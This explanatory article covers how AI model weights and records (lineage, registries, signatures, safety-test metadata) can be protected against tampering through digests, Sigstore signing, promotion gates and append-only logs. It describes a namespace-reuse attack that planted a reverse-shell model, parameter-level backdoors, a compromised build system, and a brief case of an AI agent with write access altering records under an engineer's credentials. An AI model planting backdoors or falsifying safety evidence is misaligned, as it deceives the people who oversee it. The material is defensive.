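# Protecting AI model records from corruption, loss and alteration

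## The records and the ways they fail

An AI model is stored as a set of large files containing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Developers save many copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and can build dozens of later models from a single checkpoint. The files show very little about where the model came from, what data went into it, or whether anyone tested it for dangerous abilities. Developers record those facts separately, and everyone else depends on the records being correct. If a record is wrong, a company can release a model it never tested, or a regulator can accept test results that belong to a different model.

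Four kinds of record matter most here. The first is *lineage*, the chain of models, data and training steps from which a model came. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) treats lineage as a graph whose nodes are datasets and sets of weights, and whose links are the operations that made one from another. A model can have several parents, because developers sometimes merge models or train a small one to imitate a large one. Engineers use lineage to trace a fault back to its source, and it can also help them find the models derived from a faulty dataset. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset behind Stable Diffusion and other image generators, and recommended withdrawing the models that developers had trained on it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody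 could automate the withdrawal, because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it.

A *model registry* is a database that links model names and versions to weight files and their records. Deployment software uses it to find the current weights, so a wrong entry affects users directly. Hugging Face, the main public hub for downloadable models, is also a registry. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) collected Hugging Face's entries, whose fields include the author, dates, licence, datasets, test results and parent model.

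A *digital signature* shows that the holder of a secret key approved a particular file. Customers and cloud companies rely on signatures to know that nobody swapped the weights in transit. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety-case metadata* ties each piece of that evidence to a model version, a test version and a date. Regulators, outside testers and the people who decide on a release rely on this metadata.

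### One model from training to release

Suppose a company called Aldane trains a model called Heron. Its engineers finish the long first training run and keep the last checkpoint as the base model. They fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it answers questions well. Then they compress it by quantisation, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes Heron cheaper to run and changes its answers a little. A safety team tests the compressed model, and Aldane puts it online. A careful developer would make a record at every step and identify each file by its digest, a short value computed from the file's contents.

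| Step | Result | What the record should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Base training | heron-base | Versions of the data, code and settings; digest of the weights |
| Fine-tuning | heron-chat | Digest of heron-base; fine-tuning data and settings; digest of the new weights |
| Compression | heron-chat-4bit | Digest of heron-chat; compression tool and settings; digest of the new weights |
| Evaluation | Test report | Digest of the file under test; version of each test; date; scores |
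| Deployment | Public service | Digest of the file in use; public name and address; date; who approved it |

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which reports on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models on Ascend chips, describes a real system much like this. The system covers two training stages, conversion of the weights to another format, deployment and evaluation. When each stage finishes, it writes a record, with one copy beside the files and another in a central registry. The system treats a model's public name only as an address for reaching it, since engineers may serve several versions under the same name.

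The system also grades every link in the chain. A link gets the top grade if the later stage read the earlier stage's own record, and a lower one if two separate records mention the same folder. If neither holds, the system marks the link "missing". The middle grade is weaker than it looks, because the folder names still match if someone overwrites the checkpoint in that folder between the two stages. Some evaluations also run without any deployment record, so their scores can't be traced automatically to particular weights. Engineers can also register old runs afterwards, which preserves history that would otherwise be lost but means that some records in the registry were written after the event.

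For safety, the link between a model and its evaluation matters most. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a compressed model often keeps the original's name, although compression can measurably reduce accuracy. If Aldane's team tested heron-chat and the company then released heron-chat-4bit as "Heron", the test report would be genuine but would describe a different file from the one released. *AcroMELD* (2026), a paper on software that recovers fillable PDF forms, links its final test report by digest to the exact checkpoint that produced the results. This does not make an experiment correct, as the paper acknowledges, but it does stop the reported model from differing from the tested one unnoticed.

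### Digests and signatures

A hash function takes a file of any length and produces a number of fixed length, the digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. It cuts the file into blocks of 512 bits and puts each block through 64 rounds of shifting, adding and combining. The output for one block feeds into the next, so every bit of the file affects the digest.

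The effect of a single bit is easy to see with a very small file. A computer stores the character 2 as 00110010 and the character 3 as 00110011, which differ only in the last bit. Their SHA-256 digests are:

```
2:  d4735e3a265e16eee03f59718b9b5d03019c07d8b6c51f90da3a666eec13ab35
3:  4e07408562bedb8b60ce05c1decfe3ad16b72230967de01f640b7e4729b49fce
```

The two digests differ in 130 of their 256 bits, which is typical. *Relaxation of Strict Avalanche Criterion on All SHA-256 Sub-Function Combinations* (2026) measured the effect by flipping each of the 512 input bits in turn in a million random blocks. After the full 64 rounds, each output bit changed in half of the trials, to within 0.27 percentage points. It also matters that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same digest or construct a file to fit a given digest. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls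 SHA-256 secure on those grounds.

If Heron has 70 billion weights, the 4-bit version fills about 35 gigabytes, or 280 billion bits. If one of those bits flips, the file keeps its name and size, and the model may well answer as before, but the file's digest is clearly different. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which describes a speech-recognition project, warns against relying on file size, since two files of equal size can differ in content. The project's download program rejects any model file whose digest does not match the expected one.

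A digest gives no protection against someone who can replace both the file and the digest beside it. A signature protects against this, provided the attacker lacks the signing key. In a toy example of RSA, one of the standard signature methods, Aldane multiplies two primes, 5 and 11, to get 55, and uses the primes to work out a pair of exponents, 3 and 27. If a number below 55 is raised to the power 27 and reduced to its remainder after division by 55, doing the same to the result with the power 3 gives back the original number. Aldane publishes 55 and 3 and keeps 27 secret.

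If Heron's digest is 7, Aldane computes 7²⁷, divides by 55 and uses the remainder, 28, as the signature. A customer computes 28³ = 21,952, divides by 55 and compares the remainder, 7, with the digest of the file that arrived. If someone had altered the file, its digest would be a different number, such as 8, and the check would fail. A forger needs the exponent 27, and would have to factor 55 to find it. Anyone can factor 55, so real keys use numbers of several hundred digits. Real schemes also pad the digest before signing it.

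NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) approves RSA and two other techniques, and states that their security depends on the signer keeping the private key secret. Their security also depends on no one finding a way to break the underlying mathematics. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, and said that NIST's newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Developers whose records must last for decades need a plan in case a signature method they used years ago turns out to be breakable. A forger could then produce a signature today and put an old date on it, so an old signature would prove little by itself.

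A valid signature does not prove that a record is true, since Aldane can sign a false account of Heron's training as easily as a true one. With ordinary software, an outsider can partly address this problem by rebuilding a program from its source code and comparing digests. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for models because small differences in the order of operations and in rounding build up over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure yield different weights. Someone who broke into the training cluster could plant a hidden behaviour in Heron, and the file would still come with valid signatures.

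### Why a name is weaker than a digest

A model's full name on Hugging Face is its author's account name followed by the model's own name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the threat-research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that when an author deletes an account, anyone can register its name. A stranger can then upload a different model under the old full name, and every program that fetches the model by that name will download the stranger's version.

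Google's Vertex AI platform listed some Hugging Face models as verified although their authors' accounts no longer existed. Saraf and Balassiano registered one of those accounts, recreated the model's name, and uploaded a model with code that opened a connection back to their own machine. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the container that ran the model. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and a search of GitHub turned up thousands of open-source projects that refer to models with reusable names. Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans daily for orphaned models and blocks their deployment. The underlying weakness remained when Saraf and Balassiano published their report in September.

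Deleting an account is riskier if its models were first transferred to another account. Suppose Aldane publishes Heron from an account named AldaneLabs, later moves it to a new account, and deletes the old one. A plain deletion would give users an error they would notice, but after a transfer, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so they keep working. If an attacker then registers AldaneLabs and uploads a model named Heron, the redirect stops and the same requests return the attacker's model with no interruption in service.

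Saraf and Balassiano advise users to keep their own copy of important models and to request a specific commit when downloading. A commit is a saved state of the repository, with an identifier that the version-control system computes from its contents. An attacker's new repository does not contain the old commit, so the download fails instead of fetching the attacker's files. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) follows this practice for every model in its experiments, recording the commit and file digests instead of the "main" branch, whose contents can change.

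Records still need names as well as digests, because a digest identifies a file without showing whether it is the current one. Someone at Aldane must keep a list that matches "Heron, current version" to a digest, and anyone who can edit that list can point the name at other weights while every digest remains correct.

### What goes wrong, and who can cause it

*Accidental corruption* is an unintended change to a file or record. Someone can detect it by recomputing the digest, provided the stored digest is intact. *Deliberate alteration* is changing a record to make it false, for example by swapping a digest, backdating the record or removing a failed test from the list.

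*Silent loss*, where a record disappears or never existed and nobody notices, is harder to spot because a digest check needs a file to run on. Gaps are common on public hubs. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% name a base model and 7.1% name their training datasets. Some of the others have no base model, so the first figure overstates the gap, but every trained model had training data. Missing entries also mislead people who study the remaining records. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes "lineage mirages", false patterns caused by missing information. In its example, someone fine-tunes model A into B and compresses B into C. Without a record of the fine-tuning, an auditor can see that B came from A but not what changed.

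Lost training records are especially hard to replace, because rerunning the training does not reproduce the model. Sometimes a copy turns up elsewhere. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026), a robotics paper, reports that the public repository lacked the full training programs, which the author recovered from old installers and then hashed. The hashes can show that the programs have not changed since they were recovered, but not that they were the ones used in training.

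A damaged record may have any of five causes: a hardware or software fault, an outside attacker, a single insider, the developer as an organisation, or an AI agent with write access. The damage often does not show which one was responsible. For example, a missing report of a bad test result for Heron looks the same whether the cause was a storage bug or a cover-up.

Aldane's own access controls, the permissions that decide who may read or change what, protect against some of these causes much better than others. They offer almost no protection against faults, because a failing disk can corrupt records regardless of permissions, and a faulty program can damage whatever it has permission to write. They are designed to stop outside attackers, and they do stop those who cannot obtain valid credentials or take over a trusted system. Early in 2026, attackers got into the automated build system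 of LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting to AI models, and published a release with a backdoor. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that a build system continues to issue valid signatures after an attacker takes control of it.

Access controls can protect records from a lone insider if the company sets them up for it. In *AI4DVault*, Sabane and Bissyande propose a registry design that nobody has yet fully built. They list insiders among the likely adversaries, whether they act on purpose or by mistake. The design requires several people to approve sensitive changes, and it logs every attempt. This works as long as the insider does not also administer the permissions and the logs.

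An AI agent with write access resembles an insider, and narrow permissions limit it in the same way. But the agent can be harder to guard against than a person. If it works under an engineer's credentials, the log will attribute its actions to the engineer. Requiring two parties to approve a change also adds little protection if both are copies of the same model.

Access controls do not protect records from the developer as an organisation. Aldane's management decides who holds which permissions, so it can grant itself whatever it needs, and a two-person rule fails when both people follow the same instruction. Common lineage systems such as OpenLineage and Apache Atlas do not address this case either. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), they rely on the catalogue being trustworthy and offer no way to detect tampering with it. Better designs have mostly not been put into practice. *Operationalizing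 Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, audit and record-keeping for AI systems and found many architectures and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic production settings.

### Four views and three disputed questions

Proposals for protecting the records differ mainly in whom people must trust. Some propose that developers sign a list of each model's files and digests, so that anyone can detect a later change by somebody else. Others want developers to enter digests of their records in a public log that outsiders watch, so that a developer cannot alter its own earlier records unnoticed. A third proposal is for governments or independent bodies to hold copies, so that the evidence survives a developer's accidents or bad faith. A fourth relies less on records and looks for evidence in the model itself. The *International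 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes methods for inferring whether one model is a modified version of another, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers such methods possible to circumvent but often informative.

The disputes center on three practical questions. Can anyone repair a damaged record without creating a way to falsify it? How many copies of the weights should exist, given that each copy protects against loss but also gives thieves another target? Can safety evidence stay complete and linked to the right model as developers keep fine-tuning and compressing models they have already tested?

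## The view that developers should sign their own records

The easiest way to protect a record is for the people who wrote it to sign it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) argues for doing this with AI models. The coalition, an industry project with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and IBM, recommends an approach called the *claimant model*. A developer signs claims about a model, and each customer decides whose claims to believe. If a claim proves false, customers can stop trusting whoever signed it.

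The approach comes from web security. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for a program that runs public logs, illustrates it with certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the keys of websites. A browser accepts the authority's certificate and opens the page. Only the website's owner knows whether they asked for the certificate, and if they didn't, the browser's maker can remove the authority from its trusted list. In the model's terms, the authority is the claimant, the browser is the believer, the website's owner is the verifier, and the browser's maker is the arbiter. The model also requires every claim to be falsifiable, which is a problem for AI records.

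The coalition distinguishes three kinds of claim. An *integrity claim* states that a model has a certain digest. A *provenance claim* states that someone made the model by a certain process from certain inputs. A *property claim* states something else about the model, such as its score on a test. Aldane might sign one of each for Heron:

| Claim | Example | Who could catch a false one |
|---|---|---|
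| Integrity | heron-chat-4bit has digest D | Anyone with the files |
| Provenance | Aldane made heron-chat-4bit by compressing heron-chat with tool T and settings S | Someone with heron-chat, the tool and the settings |
| Property | heron-chat-4bit scores 81% on version 3 of a safety test | Someone with the test and access to the model |

Different people can check different claims. In an example from Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model*, a phone maker's security team checks the digest and version number of an update, and an outside security company checks it for malware.

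Signing has several advantages. Aldane can start without waiting for a regulator or a new institution. Customers can automate signature checks and reject every model from a signer they no longer trust. Aldane also can't easily disown a signed test report. If the report turns out to be false, the company has to admit that it signed a false report or say that someone misused its key.

Signatures also catch changes that testing would probably miss. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish where a model came from before they study its behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A customer could run thousands of ordinary tests without triggering it. If an attacker made those changes after Aldane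 signed Heron, comparing digests once would reveal them.

### How model signing works

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes a common format for these signatures. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes the specification. The developer carries out the first four steps below, and the customer carries out the last two.

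1. Hash each file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process. For very large files, the developer can hash sections separately and in parallel.
2. Build the manifest, a list of every file's path and digest.
3. Put the manifest in canonical form, meaning one fixed order and layout. Without this step, two programs could write the same list with different spacing and get different digests for it.
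4. Sign the manifest and save the signature in a separate file, so that the model's own files stay as they were.
5. Check the signature and the signer's identity, then recompute the digest of every file received.
6. Compare the new digests with those in the manifest, and reject the model if any differ.

Suppose Heron consists of three tiny files, each holding a single character: 2 for the weights, 1 for the settings and 4 for the tokenizer. Aldane signs a manifest of their SHA-256 digests. On the way to a customer, an attacker changes the weights from 2 to 3. The customer's program then finds the following (the table shows the first eight characters of each digest):

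| File | Signed manifest | File received | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| heron.weights | d4735e3a | 4e074085 | No |
| config.json | 6b86b273 | 6b86b273 | Yes |
| tokenizer.json | 4b227777 | 4b227777 | Yes |

Aldane's signature is still valid here because the attacker didn't change the manifest, but the weights no longer match it. If the attacker edits the manifest to match the new weights, the signature fails instead. The attacker could also sign the edited manifest with a different key. That signature would be mathematically valid, so the customer has to check that it was made with Aldane's key.

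One signature over the whole list also prevents someone from combining genuine files from different versions, which separate signatures would allow. Verification also fails if a file is deleted, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates by signing one of IBM's Granite models and then removing its configuration file.

The time needed to hash a large model depends heavily on how engineers do it. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that a model with 1.6 billion parameters took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. Their software hashes models on graphics processors instead, up to 269 times faster. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that hashing a 140-gigabyte download as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added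 53%.

### Signing without a permanent key

Traditionally, Aldane would keep one secret signing key for years, and anyone who copied it could sign as Aldane until the company noticed and warned its customers. Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools and services, removes the need for a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how to sign models this way.

The signing program first logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, which confirms who or what is asking. The program then creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the login and issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. The program signs the manifest, and Sigstore records the signing and its time in a public log. Nobody needs the secret key again, so nobody has to store it or guard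 it against theft. A customer can still check the signature years after the certificate expires, because the log shows that the program signed while the certificate was valid.

The identity can belong to an automated process as well as to a person. A customer could require a signature from Aldane's training workflow and refuse one from an individual employee. An attacker who takes over the workflow can still get certificates, but can sign only while they control it, since there is no permanent key to steal.

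The instructions for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explain that companies can run Sigstore privately. This suits secret models, but Aldane would then run the certificate authority and the log itself. Its own engineers would benefit from the checks, but outsiders would have to trust Aldane for all of them.

### Bills of materials and the promotion gate

A *bill of materials* for AI is a machine-readable list of the parent models, datasets, code and tools that went into a model. It puts many provenance claims in one document, and a signature can tie that document to the model's digest. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as ways to list the components of ordinary software. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) suggests that buyers could require such a list and combine it with technical checks in proportion to the risk.

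Signatures and lists help only if someone checks them before using the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a *promotion gate*, an automatic checkpoint that a model must pass before it enters training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate checks the file format, verifies signatures and attestations, and scans for malicious code. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the model and records the reasons.

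Suppose heron-chat-4bit arrives at Aldane's deployment system without a signed test report. The gate quarantines the model and lists the report as missing, and the model can't go online for the public until the safety team supplies it. If the report's signature is invalid, Aldane's policy could block the model outright.

Tan and colleagues present a design and an evaluation plan but no results. They plan to measure how many attacks the gate catches, how much delay it adds, how often it stops harmless models and how often staff make exceptions. The exceptions could determine whether a gate works in practice, because most public models lack even basic lineage information. A strict gate would stop many of them, and engineers with deadlines would ask for waivers.

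The point at which files are checked also matters. Kliukovkin studied KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of computers. In its common setup, KServe approves a deployment before downloading the weights, so the approval step never examines the files. Kliukovkin has proposed having the component that downloads the files also check them. That component would refuse to start the model after any error, including a missing signature, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature file. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

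Even a gate in the right place can accept the wrong model. If an attacker replaces Heron with last year's version, which Aldane also signed, the signature check still passes. The gate therefore also needs to check the model's name and version against the ones expected. Kliukovkin leaves open how the gate should detect that a version is out of date.

### Who signs models today

The tools are ready for use, and a few large companies have adopted them. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, by Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, announced the OpenSSF signing library in April 2025. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google, which helped build the library, recommends signing models during training and checking the signature before every use.

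Google also worked with Kaggle, its platform for sharing models and datasets, on a system that signs each model with the uploader's identity during upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the specification. However, the work it describes is a prototype and an experiment, which is stronger evidence that automatic signing can work than that Kaggle's users have it.

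So far these signatures mostly cover integrity claims. In October 2025 the library's instructions still listed signed model cards, which summarise a model's training and tests, as a future feature. Kliukovkin found that operators who download models to serve them still have to verify signatures by hand.

Much less is public about the companies with the most capable models. The adoption reports from NVIDIA, Google and OpenSSF concern models that other people download, while the leading developers keep their best weights in-house. None of these reports covers how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind run their internal registries, including whether they sign every checkpoint and who can replace an entry. An Anthropic employee co-chairs the technical committee of the Coalition for Secure AI, but the coalition's only case study is about NVIDIA. Outsiders can't infer from this that frontier developers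 sign their own records internally.

### False claims and replacement records

A signature does not make a claim true, so the claimant model relies on somebody discovering false claims. Its strength depends on how easily outsiders can check each claim. Anyone with the files can check an integrity claim. Provenance claims are harder to check, and the difficulty varies between the steps of a model's history.

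Compression is one of the more checkable steps, but the records often lack what a check needs. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded the full software environment used for compression, so an outsider could not repeat the process from the record and compare digests to catch a compressor who had planted a backdoor.

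Better records would largely fix this. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate files from four of the collections. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After they added two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, seven of eight files matched the originals bit for bit on standard PC processors. If Aldane recorded those details for heron-chat-4bit, an auditor with access to heron-chat could repeat the compression and catch a false claim, but would not learn whether heron-chat itself was safe.

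Nobody can check the original training in the same way, because repeating it gives different weights. Aldane could sign a statement that Heron's training data contained no stolen medical records, and outsiders would have almost no way to disprove it. A false claim about a safety test is easier to catch if an outsider has both the test and the model.

Distrust is also a weaker punishment for some developers than for others. A small company's customers on a public hub can switch to one of its many competitors, but a government that depends on one of the few frontier developers may find it impractical to stop trusting that developer's signature. The Coalition for Secure AI overstates the protection when it writes that signing makes developers immune to claims of negligence, because a signature on a careless test report would be evidence against the signer.

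The most serious objection is that a developer can replace a signed record. Suppose Heron fails a safety test in March, and Aldane signs the report. In June, Aldane's managers delete the report, order a new test under easier conditions and sign the passing result. The June report and its signature are both genuine, and nothing in them shows that the March report existed. Someone who kept a copy of the March report could expose the company, but signing a report doesn't ensure that anyone keeps a copy.

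The coalition proposes signing early and involving separate systems. An insider can tamper with a model between the end of training and its release, so a signature made at the end of training gives more protection than one made on publication day. Gan and Ghodsi cite an insider attack at ByteDance, where an intern sabotaged internal models. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, so its signatures don't cover the time between training and release.

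Separate signers make such an attack harder. Aldane's training system could sign heron-base as soon as training finishes, its testing system could sign the test report, and its release team could sign the published files. An engineer who wanted to swap the weights secretly would then need to control several systems or find accomplices. This is a good defence against a lone insider or an outside attacker.

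It does much less against Aldane's management, which controls all of those systems. If an outside tester signs the safety report under its own identity, Aldane cannot rewrite the result without that tester's help. Aldane can still withhold an unwelcome report if the tester has agreed to stay silent. The number of signatures therefore matters less than whether at least one signer can refuse the developer's orders.

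### Signatures over ten years

Suppose a regulator requires Aldane to keep Heron's records until 2036. In 2026 the company signs them with a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, a common type that the Sigstore library's instructions use as an example. If someone breaks that signature method in 2032, an auditor in 2036 could not tell the original records from a backdated forgery by the signature alone.

A *trusted timestamp* helps by establishing the date. Aldane computes a digest of the record and its signature, then sends the digest to an independent timestamp authority. The authority adds the time and signs the result without seeing the record. If the authority's signature is still reliable in 2036, the auditor knows that the record and Aldane's signature existed before anyone could forge them.

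The authority's signature also becomes less secure over time, so Aldane has to renew the protection. In 2027, for example, it could bundle the record, the original signature and the first timestamp, and get a new timestamp for the bundle that uses a stronger method. If someone breaks the old method in 2032, the second timestamp still proves that the bundle existed in 2027. Each renewal must come before the previous method fails. A renewal in 2033 would be too late, because the bundle might by then contain a forgery.

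Re-signing by Aldane alone gives less protection, because the company could alter the record before signing it again and, once the old method is broken, forge a matching old signature. An outside timestamp over the original prevents this. Hash functions can weaken too, and Aldane would then need to hash the files again with a new function. It can't do that for weights it has deleted, even if it kept their digests.

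The December 2026 statement by OpenAI and Anthropic makes the timing harder to judge. The companies said that the weaknesses they found lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They have not named the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a signature from 2025 used an affected algorithm, or when somebody first became able to forge it. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

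US government advice only partly shows which methods are at risk. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that companies widely use to sign software. The agency did not say that anyone had broken them, and it suggested longer RSA keys as a stopgap. Experts quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* said 256-bit elliptic-curve methods might be weak, but they did not know what the companies had found. With so little information, Aldane's safest course is to get post-quantum timestamps for its existing records now.

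The newer methods may not last ten years either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was at risk. ML-DSA, one of NIST's approved post-quantum signature methods, relies on mathematical structures called lattices. Anthropic said its later work on lattices had no practical consequences for present systems but lowered the company's long-term confidence in this kind of mathematics.

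Aldane can hedge by signing each record with two methods that depend on different mathematics. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes changes that let Sigstore's users choose among signing algorithms. The security company also wrote code for ML-DSA, which depends on lattices, and LMS, which depends on hash functions. Post-quantum signatures are larger, at 3,309 bytes for one version of ML-DSA compared with about 72 for a common elliptic-curve signature, according to OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026). The extra storage is significant for a public service that holds a great many signatures, but negligible beside Heron's 35 gigabytes of weights.

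## The view that outsiders should watch a log the developer cannot rewrite

Aldane was able to replace its March report of a failed test in June because it kept the only list of its reports. Supporters of public logs would let the company keep writing its own records but prevent it from changing them later without being noticed. Each time Aldane finished a record, it would send the record's digest to an *append-only log*, a list built so that outsiders can tell if anyone removes or changes an old entry. If Aldane had logged the March report in March, the entry would have remained even if the company deleted its copy of the report in June, and an auditor could have demanded the report that matched the entry.

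The best argument for a log is that it protects the records from people who may control them in future. As transparency.dev, a website about these logs, points out, if one organisation keeps the records alone, everyone has to trust its security practices and future owners as well as its present staff. Heron's records have to last until 2036. By then Aldane may have new owners, or an intruder may have its administrators' passwords, but neither could rewrite what the company logged in 2026 without being noticed. A log also helps if someone breaks Aldane's signature method, because a forger could not add a backdated report to the 2026 entries undetected.

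Some engineers think signatures achieve little without a log. *Best practices for signature verifcation* (Funk, 2025) quotes the free-software developer Simon Josefsson, who considers signatures without transparency ineffective against practical attacks. Programmers using the Go language already depend on such a log. It holds the digests of Go's shared code modules, and the download tool uses it to detect a swapped file, according to Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025).

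### A tree of digests

A *Merkle tree* lets anyone check a single entry in a log without a copy of the whole list. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of the results, until only one digest remains. If the operator instead hashed the whole list at once and published that digest after each new entry, checking one entry would require a copy of the whole list.

A toy hash function makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Multiply the left digest by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits. Suppose a log has eight entries, and entry 3, with digest 85, is Aldane's failed March test. The first two entries have digests 12 and 47, so their pair gets 3×12 + 7×47 = 365, or 65. The whole tree looks like this:

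```
all eight                      39
                           /         \
fours                  97              64
                     /    \          /    \
pairs              65      86      46      18
                  /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
digests          12  47  85  33  61  09  74  28
entry             1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8
```

The operator signs the top digest, 39, together with the number of entries. Engineers call the signed result the *tree head*.

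Now suppose Aldane persuades the operator to replace the failed report with a pass, whose digest is 44. Four of the tree's fifteen digests change:

| Part of the tree | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 3 | 85 | 44 |
| Entries 3 and 4 | 86 | 63 |
| Entries 1 to 4 | 97 | 36 |
| All eight entries | 39 | 56 |

Anyone who wrote down 39 can see that somebody has changed the history. With the toy function, a cheat could hide the change by also altering entry 4 from 33 to 22, which brings the top digest back to 39. Nobody knows how to find such a compensating change for SHA-256.

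Real logs must also hash entries differently from pairs of digests. *RFC 9162*, a specification for logs of web certificates by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, adds one fixed byte to the front of every entry before hashing it and a different byte to the front of every pair. Otherwise, someone could pass off the two digests in a pair as an entry that nobody submitted.

### Proofs of inclusion and growth

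Suppose a customer has the March report, with digest 85, and the tree head, 39. To prove that the report is in the log, the operator sends three digests: 33, 65 and 64. The customer combines them with 85, one level at a time:

```
3×85 + 7×33 = 486, so 86
3×65 + 7×86 = 797, so 97
3×97 + 7×64 = 739, so 39
```

The result matches the tree head, so the report is in the log. This is an *inclusion proof*. Each extra digest doubles the number of entries a proof can cover, from two to four to eight, so a proof of *k* digests covers 2ᵏ entries. Twenty digests can cover 1,048,576 entries. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, so Aldane can store the proof beside the report.

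A *consistency proof* shows that new entries have been added to a log without changing the old ones. Suppose a regulator saved the tree head when the log had six entries. The top digest then combined 97, for the first four entries, with 46, for the next two: 3×97 + 7×46 = 613, shortened to its last two digits, 13. The log now has eight entries and a top digest of 39. The operator sends the regulator 97, 46 and 18.

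The regulator first combines 97 and 46 and gets 13, which matches the saved head. It then combines 46 with 18 to get 64, and 97 with 64 to get 39, which matches the new head. Since the same 97 and 46 lead to both heads, the first six entries have not changed. If the operator had altered entry 3, the first four entries would now give 36, and combining that with 46 would give 30 instead of 13. The regulator does this without reading any entries. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 digests.

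### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator can get around both proofs by keeping two trees, which is called a *split view*. Customers see a tree with head 56, in which Heron passed, and the regulator sees one with head 39, in which it failed. Both trees grow normally and every proof is valid. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge the problem, leave its solution outside their specification, and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Split views have occurred in certificate logs, according to Dahlberg's *Follow up from weekly meet*.

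Customers and the regulator would discover the trick at once if they compared tree heads, but they rarely do. A *witness*, an independent party that remembers the last tree head it approved for each log, makes the comparison for them. When the operator presents a new head, the witness checks the consistency proof and countersigns only if the new tree extends the old one. A witness that has approved 39 will refuse 56 and any later head that extends it. Customers accept only tree heads with enough countersignatures.

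transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that a log has only grown. Protecting against split views takes several, because the operator could show conflicting trees to different witnesses. If customers require *k* countersignatures from a pool of *n* witnesses, two conflicting trees need 2*k* countersignatures between them, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must countersign both. With 15 witnesses and a requirement of 10, the operator would have to corrupt at least five. But if six witnesses are offline, customers can't accept any new tree head.

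Countersignatures also protect a customer who is cut off from everyone else. Dahlberg gives the example of the iPhone in the San Bernardino case, which the FBI wanted Apple to help unlock. An isolated phone can't compare tree heads with other phones, but it can check countersignatures that arrive with a software update. A government running Heron on a network with no internet connection would be in the same position.

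*Monitors* read the log's entries, which witnesses don't do, and look for any that should not be there. If a thief signs a fake Heron in Aldane's name and logs it, Aldane can find the entry only if someone is checking the log. Trail of Bits has improved a free monitoring program for Sigstore's log and proposes a hosted service that would send alerts to people who don't want to run the program themselves.

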